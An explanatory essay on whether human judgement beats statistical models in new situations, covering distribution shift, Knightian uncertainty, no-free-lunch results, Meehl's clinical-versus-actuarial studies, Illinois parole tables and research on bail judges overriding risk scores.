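# Human judgement against statistical models when the situation is new

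## What is being compared, and why a learned model can fail

A statistical model is a rule that turns data into predictions using past frequencies or fitted patterns. The simplest models add up a few weighted scores, and the largest are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers. Lenders use models to estimate who will repay, hospitals who will fall ill, and weather services where a storm will go. All of these models rely on past patterns, and people have long doubted them for that reason.

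Those who doubt that a model can handle a new situation usually also claim that a person can. The strongest version of their argument is that a model contains only what it learned from its data, so when the situation changes, it keeps making equally precise predictions without detecting the change. A person can notice that the situation is new, ask what is behind it, and work out what to do. Neth and Gigerenzer (2015) make a more general argument in *Heuristics*, that probability theory and statistics are the best tools when people know all the options, consequences and probabilities, but that simple, robust rules of thumb work better for most problems that matter, where people lack this knowledge. Gigerenzer, a psychologist, made a similar distinction in an interview about AI, Fractal's *Human decision making in the time of growing automation*, where he said that AI has succeeded in stable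 situations, in which tomorrow is likely to resemble today. But a computer can also follow a simple rule of thumb, so an argument for simple rules doesn't by itself favour human judgement.

### What the data cover

A model's training distribution is the range and mix of situations it learned from. A situation unlike any of those is out of distribution. How badly a model does in such a situation depends partly on what it learned from its data, which may be a set of separate regularities or a world model. *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as an internal representation of an environment, including its rules, objects and causal relations. It is used to predict what will happen next, or the consequences of an action before anyone takes it.

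The difference can stay hidden until something changes. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* describes a language model that researchers at Harvard and MIT trained to give directions in Manhattan. It gave nearly perfect routes between any two points, but its performance collapsed when the researchers blocked 1% of the streets at random. The model could have routed around the closures if it had a consistent internal street map, but it had a patchwork of corner-by-corner guesses that happened to agree with the map when no streets were blocked.

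### Two ways for the world to change

Write x for what a model receives about a case and y for the outcome it has to predict. The probability of meeting a particular case with a particular outcome splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

P(x) describes which situations occur, and P(y | x) describes what follows from them. Distribution shift is a change in either factor after training. In covariate shift, only P(x) changes. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to sort cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, but the training data contained no cartoons. In concept shift, P(y | x) changes, so the same description of a case now goes with a different outcome.

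In an invented example, a lender has 1,000 applicants and knows only whether each has held a steady job for two years. Half of them have. In the lender's records, 95% of people with steady jobs repay and 85% of the others default. The obvious rule is to predict that applicants with steady jobs will repay and the rest will default. This rule is right for 475 + 425 = 900 applicants, or 90%.

| | Steady job | No steady job | Accuracy of the rule |
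|---|---|---|---|
| At training | 500 people, 95% repay | 500 people, 85% default | 90% |
| After covariate shift | 100 people, 95% repay | 900 people, 85% default | 86% |
| After concept shift | 500 people, 30% repay | 500 people, 85% default | 57.5% |

In the middle row, the mix of applicants has changed. The rule loses a little accuracy because more people now fall in the group that is harder to predict, but it is still the best rule anyone could build from that one fact. In the bottom row, the town's largest employer is about to close. The applicants look exactly as they did before, so checking incoming applications would reveal nothing unusual, but the rule is now wrong about 70% of the people it approves.

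The closure worsens the model's stated probabilities even more than its accuracy. The Brier score is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes, so lower is better. For people with steady jobs, a model that gives a 95% chance of repayment scores about 0.05 before the closure and about 0.63 after it. Always answering 50% would score 0.25.

The model failed because it lacked a variable, the health of the employer, which had been constant throughout the records. Missing variables seem to be a typical problem with data in rows and columns. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) says concept shift is prevalent in such data because of missing variables and hidden confounders, which are unrecorded causes that affect both the inputs and the outcome. In image recognition, covariate shift is the more common problem, because people keep labelling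 pictures the same way.

The division between covariate shift and concept shift breaks down in the case that matters most here, when the training data contain nothing like the new situation. Chen and Xia (2026) point out in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that P(y | x) then has no definite old value. Any value is compatible with the training data, so the size of the shift is undefined. They instead pair new situations with nearby old ones and compare the outcomes within each pair. From this they derive an upper limit on the error in the new setting, which is the old error plus one term for each kind of shift, scaled by how sharply the model's output and the penalty for mistakes can vary. This limit is useful for diagnosis, but measuring the concept shift requires outcomes from both settings, and nobody has outcomes from the new one when it first arises.

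### Risk and uncertainty

Economists drew a similar boundary a century ago by asking when a probability means anything. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, used "risk" for cases where the distribution of outcomes in a group of instances is known, by calculation or from past statistics. He used "uncertainty" for cases where no one can form such a group because the situation is "in a high degree unique". His example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. There are not enough similar decisions on record to tabulate, so the manufacturer has to make an estimate and then estimate how far to trust it.

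Knight did not think the boundary was sharp. He wrote that nothing in experience is absolutely unique, and that anyone with a loose enough idea of similarity can assemble a class of cases. Decisions range by degrees from fire insurance to the wholly singular. John Maynard Keynes, whose *Treatise on Probability* came out in the same year, also treated uncertainty as a matter of degree. Dow (2019), in *Risk and uncertainty*, argues that Keynes saw quantifiable risk as the special case. In all other cases, belief rests partly on the "weight" of an argument, which is roughly the amount of evidence behind it. Keynes (1937) wrote in *The General Theory of Employment* that roulette is not uncertain in his sense and the weather is only moderately so, but that about the prospect of a European war or the price of copper twenty years ahead "we simply do not know". He added that people must still act,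 so they behave as if they had calculated the probabilities.

The opposing school held that a probability is always available, since a person's willingness to bet reveals one. Its main argument, known as the Dutch book, is that anyone whose betting odds are inconsistent can be led to accept a set of bets that each look attractive but together guarantee a loss. Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) turned this idea into a full theory of rational choice, and by the 1960s the economist Milton Friedman was willing to treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event".

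Savage himself confined the theory to "small worlds", and thought it would be "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to treat every world as small. *Making decisions in large worlds* recounts how he used two proverbs to draw the distinction. In a small world you can always look before you leap, while in a large one there are bridges you can't cross until you come to them. *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Binmore, 2017) explains that before the theory applies, Savage's decision-maker has to think through every piece of news that might arrive and adjust any gut feelings that clash. Where that is impossible, a surprise is a good reason to think again from the start, and nobody has a formal account of how to do so. Binmore also notes that Savage's axioms require consistency but not accuracy. The lender's model, for example, has perfectly consistent probabilities but gives 95% where the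 true figure is 30%.

The British economists Kay and King (2020) give the modern restatement in *Radical Uncertainty*. They separate uncertainty that someone can resolve, by looking up a fact or using a known distribution, from uncertainty that nobody can resolve. In the second case people often do not even know what kinds of things might happen, but radical uncertainty also covers many events they can imagine. Kay uses the coronavirus as an example in an essay also titled *Radical Uncertainty*. Many people expected a pandemic at some point, but he sees no sense in asking for the probability that one would break out in Wuhan in December 2019. Kay responds to the Dutch book argument that sensible people decline most bets.

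Kay's position seems too strong if it rules out numerical probabilities altogether. A forecaster can attach a probability to almost any event with a clear deadline, and a Brier score over many such events measures how accurate the probabilities were. But Kay is still right that under extreme uncertainty, past frequencies do not supply the probabilities, or even the full list of outcomes, so anyone who gives a probability is drawing on something else. Defenders of human judgement have to show that people have something better to draw on.

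### Four different claims

"People do better when the situation is new" can mean several things, and evidence for one may not support another. Suppose a loan officer at the same lender reads in the local paper that the factory is closing.

A loan officer might forecast that 40% of the applicants with steady jobs will repay, and so claim to predict better than the model. Testing that claim requires forecasts from both on the same cases, made before the outcomes are known and scored by the same measure. It also requires enough cases from after the change to rule out luck. One person correctly predicting one crisis is weak evidence, because if enough people make predictions, someone will have predicted it.

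Or she might offer no figure at all and say only that the old records no longer apply to these people. She would then be claiming to detect a model's failure. The psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared clinicians with formulas in the 1950s, proposed testing such claims by counting how often clinicians are right when they say "this one is different". Recht (2025) quotes the passage in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*. The count has to include both false alarms and changes that nobody flagged, since an officer who announces a crisis every month will miss none. Counting is necessary because, as Knight observed, the confidence people feel in their judgements is largely independent of what the judgements are worth.

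Acting better is different again, because the officer may have no idea how many borrowers will repay and still limit the damage by making smaller loans or asking for a guarantor. Kay recommends such choices under radical uncertainty, preferring a plan that will still work when something unexpected happens to one that is optimal in theory. The evidence for acting better has to be results, measured in money, lives or time, and a fair comparison must let the model choose actions too. Nobody observes what would have happened under a different choice, so good evidence comes from experiments, simulators or many comparable episodes rather than one famous rescue.

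Finally, people can deliberately give a model cases unlike those it learned from. An applicant may learn that the rule rewards two years of steady work, for example, and forge the payslips. To demonstrate such a weakness, an attacker must beat the model repeatedly by a method that others can copy. Preferably, the attacker would do worse than the model on ordinary cases, and someone should check whether retraining fixes the weakness. Success is little evidence of the attacker's judgement in general, since forging payslips takes no special insight into who repays loans.

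### People learn from the past too

A good objection to this dates from 1952, when the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill answered doctors who rejected statistics on the ground that every patient is unique. If that were true, he wrote in a passage that Recht quotes, "the bottom falls out of the clinical approach as well as the statistical". A doctor picks a treatment because of what happened to earlier patients, whether there were two or three of them or twenty. Human experience is also a sample from the past, usually a smaller one than the model's. Recht concludes that if new cases are completely unlike old ones, neither the clinician nor the actuary can predict what will happen.

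Research on expertise strengthens the objection. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that the worth of an intuition depends on how predictable the environment is and how much opportunity the person has had to learn its regularities. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, likewise hold that experience gives accurate feedback only where the task is predictable. Statistical models do well under much the same conditions. When a market, a hospital ward or a coastline changes, a veteran's intuition may therefore become unreliable at the same time as the model, and the veteran may be slower to find out.

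Mathematical results called the no-free-lunch theorems show, in the most general form, that no learner can generalise from data without assumptions that the data did not supply. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) give a small example in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*. Each morning for three days, someone guesses whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on earlier days. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods of guessing. Each method is right every day in one history, wrong every day in another, wrong on one day in three histories, and wrong on two days in the other three. Averaged over all eight histories, every method is right half the time, including one that expects the opposite of what happened before.

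Experience alone cannot fill the gap, because deciding which lessons carry over to a new problem is itself a learning problem. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) extends the argument to evolution. In its example, each creature follows a fixed rule from inputs to responses, and every conceivable rule is equally common at the start. Over three days, selection removes every creature that gives a wrong response. On the fourth day, the survivors face a new input and do no better than chance. The theorem therefore applies to people too, however long their careers or their evolutionary history.

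Some methods are still better than others, because some assumptions improve predictions in the actual world. The average over histories treats every conceivable world as equally likely, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald observe that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Hill's argument also doesn't imply that people and models fail at the same moment or to the same degree. Complete novelty is rare, and in a partly new case people and models draw on different past cases. The loan officer may have lived through another factory closure, in another town, that is not in the lender's files.

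### What a person might still have

The officer's most obvious advantage is extra information, such as something she read in the newspaper that is missing from the model's data. A broken-leg case is one where the person knows a rare and decisive fact that the model lacks. The name comes from Meehl's example of a man whom a statistical table expects to go to the cinema, although he has just broken his leg. Such facts can be very useful, but they make the comparison uneven, because the officer wins through what she was told and might lose if the model had the same information. Models can also be given extra information. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* uses a language model to add background knowledge about a field to tables of data, to make up for variables that the tables omit.

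Causal knowledge is harder to add to a model's data as another column. The officer understands that wages pay off loans and that a steady job mattered only as a sign of wages, so she can predict the direction of the change before anyone has defaulted. *Dive into Deep Learning* similarly says that a stable P(y | x) is the natural assumption where x causes y. The management scholars Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg base their case for human judgement on this kind of causal reasoning. But a causal story is still an assumption of the kind the no-free-lunch results require, and people strongly believe some that are wrong.

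People's remaining advantage is that they can act and see what happens. The officer can make twenty small loans and wait a month to learn how a town will repay. Ying and colleagues attribute much of people's speed in unfamiliar settings to this habit, which begins in infancy. People choose actions whose results will help them distinguish between rival explanations, then shift their belief towards whichever explanation predicted the result better. A few well-chosen trials can replace a great deal of passively collected data. A model that its makers fit once and then leave alone can't experiment, but an AI model can if it has a harness, the software that supplies tools, memory and a way to act. For both people and AI models, experiments take time and involve mistakes that someone must be able to tolerate. In some cases, such as predicting where a large hurricane will land, nobody can run the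 experiment at all.

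## Clinicians against formulas

Researchers first tested experts against statistical models in prisons, clinics and universities, where one year's cases look much like the last year's. Meehl collected the early studies in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) and asked whether the expert or the formula predicted more accurately. He required that both get the same facts about a person and answer a question with only a few possible outcomes, such as whether a prisoner will break parole or whether shock therapy will relieve a patient's depression.

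Meehl's question is how someone combines the facts, and the kind of fact hardly matters. A nurse's remark that a patient seems withdrawn can enter a formula as a 1 or a 0, and a psychologist can read a page of test scores and form an impression. Meehl used "clinical judgement" to mean whatever happens in the expert's head between reading the facts and making the prediction. Recht stresses how narrow these terms are. Meehl thought clinical expertise indispensable for open-ended questions, where nobody can list the possible answers in advance.

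### Parole in Illinois

The earliest comparison dates from 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied men released on parole in Illinois. He listed 21 factors, such as a man's age, his offence and whether he had ever held a job. Each factor scored 1 if favourable and 0 if not, and Burgess added up the scores. Schuessler reprinted the resulting table, which covers 1,000 men.

| Favourable factors | Men | Broke parole |
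|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1.5% |
| 14–15 | 140 | 2.2% |
| 13 | 91 | 8.8% |
| 12 | 106 | 15.1% |
| 11 | 110 | 22.7% |
| 10 | 88 | 34.1% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 43.9% |
| 5–6 | 85 | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 76.0% |

If the rule predicts success for everyone with at least ten favourable factors, 86% of its predictions of success and 51% of its predictions of failure are correct. Recht compares these figures with those of two prison psychiatrists. The first was correct in 85% of predictions of success but only 30% of predictions of failure, and the second in 80% and 51%. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe a larger study, with 1,000 men from each of three prisons and three psychiatrists. In their account, the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count of favourable factors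 at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure. The table's groups add up to exactly 1,000, so it probably covers one of the prisons.

The psychiatrists had all 21 factors and could avoid the hardest cases by calling a man uncertain, while Burgess's count had to cover everyone. Still, the count was a weaker predictor than the percentages suggest. Of the 1,000 men, 715 kept their parole, so predicting success for every man would have been right 71.5% of the time, compared with 72.2% for the cutoff at ten factors. The table is useful mainly because it separates a group in which 1 man in 68 broke parole from one in which 19 in 25 did, and a parole board can treat those groups differently.

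Parole outcomes have remained hard to predict. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, describe a study of 743 parole decisions in Pennsylvania in the late 1970s. Interviewers rated each prisoner's prospects, and over the following year no rating had a correlation above 0.06 with any outcome. A formula using three facts (type of offence, number of convictions and breaches of prison rules) had a correlation of 0.22, which is better but still accounts for only about 5% of the variation. The comparison is a little unfair to the interviewers. The board followed their recommendations in all but one case and refused parole to about 15% of the prisoners, so the study could not check whether the interviewers were right about the people they trusted least.

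### The tally of studies

Meehl found about 20 such comparisons by 1954. In 2000, William Grove and four colleagues published in full a meta-analysis of 136 studies. They included any English-language study since the 1920s that compared human and mechanical predictions of health or human behaviour, but excluded studies that applied the two methods to different people. The experts ranged from parole officials to medical specialists, and the formulas ranged from a single cutoff to early artificial intelligence. Many studies contained several comparisons, 617 in all, so Grove's team used each study's median difference as its result.

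A study counted as a win for one side if that side's lead was at least as large as the gap between 50% and 60% correct. By that standard the formula won 64 studies, the clinicians won 8, and 64 were close to a tie. Grove and Meehl note that in most of the studies the clinicians had all the formula's information and more, and that the formula never had more information than the clinicians. Neither experience nor professional training made much difference to the experts' accuracy. Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues reached a similar result in 2006. By Recht's count, 52% of their 48 predictions favoured the statistical method, 10% favoured the clinicians, and 38% showed the two performing about equally.

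Formulas have also outperformed experts well outside the clinic. In one study that Dawes and colleagues cite, loan officers looked at the finances of 60 firms, half of which went bankrupt within three years. The officers predicted which firms would fail with 74% accuracy, compared with 82% for a formula. Bishop and Trout, in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, state a "golden rule" that on the same evidence, formulas predict social outcomes at least as reliably as experts and usually more so. Their examples include a formula that beat expert tasters at predicting the auction price of mature Bordeaux.

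The eight exceptions shared no obvious feature, though Grove had hoped they would reveal some field where clinicians excel. He and Meehl attributed them to chance combined with the clinicians' extra information. Dawes and colleagues did see some clustering in medicine, and their examples support the idea that extra information helped. In one, an intensive care specialist who had examined the patients, taken their histories and gone through their X-rays predicted their outcomes better than a scoring system called APACHE-II. A later version, APACHE-III, did better than such judgement at predicting who would survive to leave hospital. Dawes and colleagues found that the formula always did better when both sides had identical data.

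Extra information often failed to help human judges. In a 1943 study, counsellors predicted the grades of new university students after reading personality tests and an eight-page questionnaire and then interviewing each student. A formula that used only an aptitude score and high-school grades predicted women's grades as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

### Why the average favours the formula

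Recht argues that statistical rules come out ahead in these comparisons almost by definition, because of how predictions are scored. Burgess's table can illustrate each step of Recht's derivation.

If each man's record contains only his total score, the 106 men with twelve favourable factors form one group with identical records. Anyone who works only from the record must give all 106 the same prediction.

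Next, choose a penalty for each prediction and average it over everyone. Call the penalty S(p, y), where p is the prediction and y is 1 if the man broke parole and 0 if he did not. Let N be the total number of men, n the number in a group, and q the share of that group who broke parole. Sorting the sum by group gives

average penalty = Σ (n / N) × [ q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0) ]

with one term for each group. A change to the prediction for one group leaves the other terms alone, so the best overall method is simply the best prediction for each group. The only thing about the men that appears inside the bracket is q. Whatever penalty the judges of the contest pick, the best prediction therefore depends on a frequency and nothing else. With the Brier score it equals the frequency, so the best forecast for each of the 106 men is a 15.1% chance of breaking parole. Doing the same for all nine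 groups gives an average score of 0.158. Stating the base rate, which is how often the outcome has occurred in the whole class of past cases (here 28.5%), would give 0.204.

Recht uses the term "metrical determinism" to mean that the choice of a measure already determines which procedure is best. Meehl made the same point in the last words of his book, "always the actuary will have the final word".

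The derivation assumes a fixed list of outcomes, because q can't be counted without one. It also assumes that the clinician and the formula use the same record, because a clinician who sees more can split a group that the formula has to treat as one. Scoring by averages is also a choice. A patient cares about one outcome, and a judge may value things that no score includes. Grove and Meehl reply that a patient facing surgery would still ask how often the operation works and how many people die of it, and would be angry to hear that statistics don't apply to unique individuals. That seems right for the prediction, but it doesn't settle what the doctor should do with it.

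The remaining assumption matters most in new situations. Nobody knows q until the outcomes are in, so a real formula has to estimate it from earlier cases, and the estimate is good only if the new cases resemble the old ones. Estimating q takes some skill even in a stable world. Twenty-one yes-or-no factors make more than two million possible records, so a sample of 1,000 men leaves almost all of them without a single case. Burgess dealt with this by treating men with the same total as alike, an assumption that could have been a bad one. Recht has therefore shown that the best possible use of a record is statistical, but not that any particular formula will beat any particular doctor. The evidence for that is still the tally of studies.

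### Crude weights and inconsistent people

Simple formulas can outperform experts. The psychologist Robyn Dawes called a linear model "improper" if its weights were not chosen to best fit the data. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models* (1979), he reported that such models could beat experts even when the weights were equal or random, as long as every factor counted in the right direction.

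Simple sums can come close to the ideal formula because the factors in these problems tend to be correlated. Suppose two test scores on the same scale have a correlation of 0.5, and the ideal formula gives the first twice the weight of the second. Adding the two scores equally still produces totals that correlate at 0.98 with the ideal ones. Getting the weights right helps a little, and in Grove's meta-analysis the fitted formulas did better than plain sums. But accuracy depends mostly on choosing the factors and knowing whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, and experts are good at both.

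Experts seem to lose to formulas because they apply their own knowledge inconsistently. Dawes and colleagues describe a method for splitting a series of expert judgements into three parts. The first is what a weighted sum of the facts would reproduce. The second is random, and shows up when the expert judges similar cases differently. The third is consistent but fits no weighted sum, so any intuition about how the facts combine should appear there. In study after study, only the first part had any relation to what happened. Experts applied their intuition reliably, but it did not improve their predictions.

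Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call the random scatter "noise" in their 2021 book of that name, and treat it as a source of error separate from bias. The Brier score shows what it costs. For a group in which a share q has the outcome, a forecaster who varies for no good reason can expect a score of

q(1 − q) + bias² + variance of the forecasts

where bias is the gap between the average forecast and q. Suppose 15% of a group will break parole, and a psychiatrist gives half of them a 5% chance and the other half 25%, depending on mood. The average forecast is exactly right, but the variance adds 0.01 to a score that would otherwise be about 0.13. A formula adds no variance of this kind, because it gives the same answer to the same facts every time.

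### The professor's broken leg

Some of the variation in a clinician's forecasts may be justified. In Meehl's broken-leg example, the actuarial table gives a Professor Glotz a 90% chance of going to the cinema on a Friday, but anyone who knows he has broken his leg will put the chance near zero. Meehl granted that the human brain might be able to detect unusual circumstances in a way that the statistical methods of his day could not.

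Such a catch improves an average score only slightly. Over 100 Fridays with ten missed films, the table's constant forecast of 90% has a Brier score of 0.09. A friend who says 0% on the one Friday of the broken leg, and otherwise agrees with the table, scores about 0.082. If the friend wrongly says 0% and the professor goes, the penalty for that night rises by 0.99, while a correct 0% lowers it by 0.81. The friend therefore has to be right in more than 55% of such calls to score better than the table.

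Grove and Meehl took the example seriously, because many different facts, each of them rare, might together affect a sizeable share of patients. But they also concluded from the tally of studies that clinicians' departures from the formula can't be right more often than not. The clinician and the formula are equally accurate where they agree, so if clinicians were usually right where they disagreed, they would be more accurate overall, and the studies show that they are not.

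Grove and Meehl then noticed a gap in this argument, because clinicians' departures from a formula are of different kinds. Suppose a clinician and a formula disagree on 200 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases. In 20 of them she has spotted an unusual fact that the formula leaves out, such as a broken leg, and she is right in 18. The other 180 disagreements come from inconsistency in how she weighs the ordinary facts, and she is right in only 72. Overall, she is right in 90 of the disputed cases and the formula is right in 110. If she had overruled the formula only in the 20, she would have been right in 16 more cases than it was. If she were forbidden to act on the unusual facts, she would do even worse than she does now. The comparisons in the meta-analysis cannot distinguish this clinician from one who never spots such facts, and in 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had tried to. They provisionally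 advised clinicians to overrule the formula rarely and only for clear-cut reasons.

A broken leg is an unusually clear reason to overrule a formula. Anyone can see the cast, and everyone agrees on how it affects a person's plans for the evening. When a parole board decides that a prisoner has had a change of heart, both the change and its effect are open to doubt. Special facts also occur on both sides of a cutoff. At the University of Oregon, Dawes told his colleagues that he was screening out doctoral applicants with low grades and test scores, but he secretly forwarded some who had other strengths. Nobody noticed, and none of these applicants got a high enough rating to have a serious chance of admission. For each of them, an applicant above the cutoff had a comparable strength.

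### What the formula takes from the clinician

The best defence of clinicians in this literature is that the winning formulas often used their observations. In a 1941 study of shock therapy for schizophrenia, the formula added up 30 items from patients' histories and psychiatric examinations, including several of the psychiatrists' own impressions of a patient's character. It correctly identified 90% of the patients who went into remission. The psychiatric staff identified 52%, even though they also judged the outcomes, which probably made their predictions look more accurate. Pathologists in a study of Hodgkin's disease also recorded useful information, but lost it when they combined it into a single judgement. They rated biopsy slides on nine features and then gave an overall rating of severity. The overall rating was almost unrelated to how long patients lived, but a formula built from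 the nine ratings had a modest relation to survival.

Experts also act on their predictions, which can distort the comparison. Staff on a psychiatric ward who expect a patient to become violent will take precautions, and if these work, the prediction is recorded as a false alarm. Dawes and colleagues dismiss this explanation because critics need a different one for every study and rarely provide data. That is a fair reply to someone who rejects the whole body of research, but the objection is still valid in individual cases, because a ward's forecasts could look poor on paper when its precautions had prevented injuries.

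### When the rates change

Nearly all of this evidence comes from conditions that suit a formula. Researchers typically tested a formula on new people from the population that had supplied the original data. The meta-analyses therefore provide little evidence about what happens after a concept shift, when the same record becomes associated with a different outcome.

Grove and Meehl consider a milder change, in which a clinic wants to borrow a formula from elsewhere. If the formula was 20% more accurate than clinicians in several other places and loses 10% in the move, it will probably still be ahead. The local staff also trained elsewhere, so their judgement may lose accuracy too. Grove and Meehl add that when the best weights for two populations differ a lot, equal weights will usually work better in the new population than weights fitted to the old one. An equal-weight formula loses less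 accuracy because it was never closely fitted to the old population.

People can also update formulas over time. Recht observes that technology companies constantly retrain their models because accuracy decays, while some medical risk scores stay the same for decades although they become ineffective within years. Dawes and colleagues answer the complaint that models are rigid by arguing that anyone can adjust a model from feedback, whereas few clinicians find out what became of their patients. They cite an analysis of 82 law schools over three years, in which a statistician predicted students' grades from their test scores and earlier marks. He moved each school's weights part of the way towards the average for all schools, and these adjusted weights generally predicted grades better than either the school's own weights from the year before or the overall average.

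If a parole board tracks people for a year, this kind of updating has to wait about a year for new outcomes. Suppose work for former prisoners dries up, and the violation rate among men with twelve favourable factors doubles from 15% to 30%. The old table's forecast is now 0.15 too low, which adds 0.15², or 0.0225, to its Brier score for that group. A psychiatrist who senses the change and gives 30% on average could do better. But if the psychiatrist's forecasts for these men scatter around 30% with a standard deviation of 15 points, the scatter adds the same 0.0225, and the psychiatrist does no better than the table. Human judgement has the advantage only if the shift is large compared with the scatter.

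Meehl's terms also allow someone to adjust the formula for the change. If the psychiatrist knows that jobs have gone, an analyst can know it too and raise the rate for every group. The old data don't show how large the increase should be, so a person has to estimate it. Dawes and colleagues accept that adjusting a model takes judgement. They want people to make the adjustment once, for the whole class of cases, and then apply the formula consistently to each prisoner. That would keep the human insight about the change and remove most of the scatter, though an analyst who misjudges the change will be wrong about everyone.

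## Overruling a working formula: judges, managers and sales planners

Since 1996, when Grove and Meehl advised clinicians to overrule formulas only rarely, courts, employers and manufacturers have routinely given people a model's answer and let them overrule it. These institutions usually hope that a person will catch the broken-leg cases, in which a rare fact the model doesn't include makes its prediction wrong. Their records let researchers check how people use this power and whether it improves the results.

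### What an override has to achieve

Suppose someone overrides a share r of a model's yes-or-no predictions, and the model was wrong in a share q of those cases. Overriding a wrong prediction makes it right, and overriding a right one makes it wrong. Accuracy therefore changes by

rq − r(1 − q) = r(2q − 1)

If a model is right 80% of the time and a person overrides 10% of its predictions at random, then q, the share of overridden predictions that were wrong, is the model's ordinary error rate of 0.2. Accuracy falls by 6 points, to 74%. If the person chooses well and q is 0.7, accuracy rises by 4 points, to 84%.

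Overrides improve accuracy only if the model was wrong in more than half of the cases people override. This model is right 80% of the time, so overrides help only if people find cases where it errs more than two and a half times as often as usual. For a model that is right 95% of the time, the threshold is ten times as often as usual, and overriding a random tenth of its predictions would lower accuracy by 9 percentage points. People whose overrides improved on a weaker model can therefore make a better model's predictions less accurate, even if their judgement hasn't changed.

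This calculation gives every mistake equal weight, but people making real decisions often consider some mistakes worse than others. A judge who fears releasing one dangerous person more than jailing several harmless ones may override a prediction she agrees with.

### Bail judges

An American bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In the courts behind the two best-known studies, the law lets judges consider only whether the person will miss a court date or be arrested again, so the judge and the formula are predicting the same thing. But nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Researchers get round this by studying courts that assign cases to judges more or less at random. Lenient and strict judges in these courts see similar defendants, so researchers can use the behaviour of people released by lenient judges to estimate how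 those jailed by strict judges might have behaved.

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used this method to compare judges working alone with a machine-learning model. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, reports that following the model could have cut either misconduct by up to 24.7% or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%. The judges released people with a predicted risk of 75% nearly as often as people with a risk of 48%. They gave too much weight to the current charge, and were most likely to release a high-risk defendant if the latest offence was minor. A second model, trained only to copy the judges' decisions, would have done better than the judges, which fits the older finding that experts apply their own knowledge inconsistently.

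In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who received a report on each defendant, with risk scores from 1 to 6 and a formula's recommendation to release or detain. The formula was a simple points system based on facts such as age, earlier arrests and pending charges. Between October 2016 and March 2020, 62 judges handled 37,855 cases and overrode the recommendation in 18% of them. They released 54% of the defendants the formula recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

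Some of these overrides may only mean that a judge prefers to release more people, or fewer. Angelova and colleagues therefore held each judge's release rate fixed. For a judge who had released 85% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if she had released the 85% with the lowest scores instead. Some of those people had actually been jailed, so to estimate what they would have done if released, the researchers looked at how misconduct varied between stricter and more lenient judges and extended the trend to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone.

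By this measure, the judges' choices led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the formula's would have, an increase of about 15%. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the formula, and 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested again. The estimated rate if everybody had been released is 14.7%, which would mean that the jailed defendants were lower-risk on average than the released ones. That gap is little larger than the standard error of the estimate, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison with the formula.

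These results depend on the extrapolation. Without it, the share of judges who did worse than the formula could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, based on the records. Angelova and colleagues also tried a more cautious version, which extended the trend only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best and worst cases beyond that point. At least 87% of the judges still did worse. The results were similar when they counted only violent offences or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society.

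Formulas don't always perform this well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first randomised field trial of risk scores in court, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70% of the time, and their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who saw none. In the same setting, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) found that the recommendations alone would have been less accurate than unaided judges, mainly because they were too harsh. The effect of forbidding overrides therefore depends on the particular formula a court uses.

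### The judges who did better

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 10% of the judges outperformed the formula, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so the true share could be tiny. But luck can't explain most of the differences between judges, because those who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise.

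Estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the best ones, so the researchers compared judges who were very likely to have done worse than the formula with all the others. Relative to the formula, the weaker judges increased misconduct by 3.5 points, while the others reduced it by 1.5 points on average. Years of experience made no clear difference, but former police officers were less likely to be in the better group.

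The better and weaker judges overrode the formula equally often, at the same risk scores, and for defendants who looked alike on the facts the formula used. Models trained to copy each group's decisions from those facts performed almost identically. The better judges did better than the model that copied them, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. The groups therefore probably differed in how they used information the formula lacked.

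Much of that information was in the written report, since judges usually decided before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes. The weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, neither of which was a strong predictor of risk. They were also more likely to release people whose reports noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim, even though these factors did help predict risk. In a survey, they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, drug use and money.

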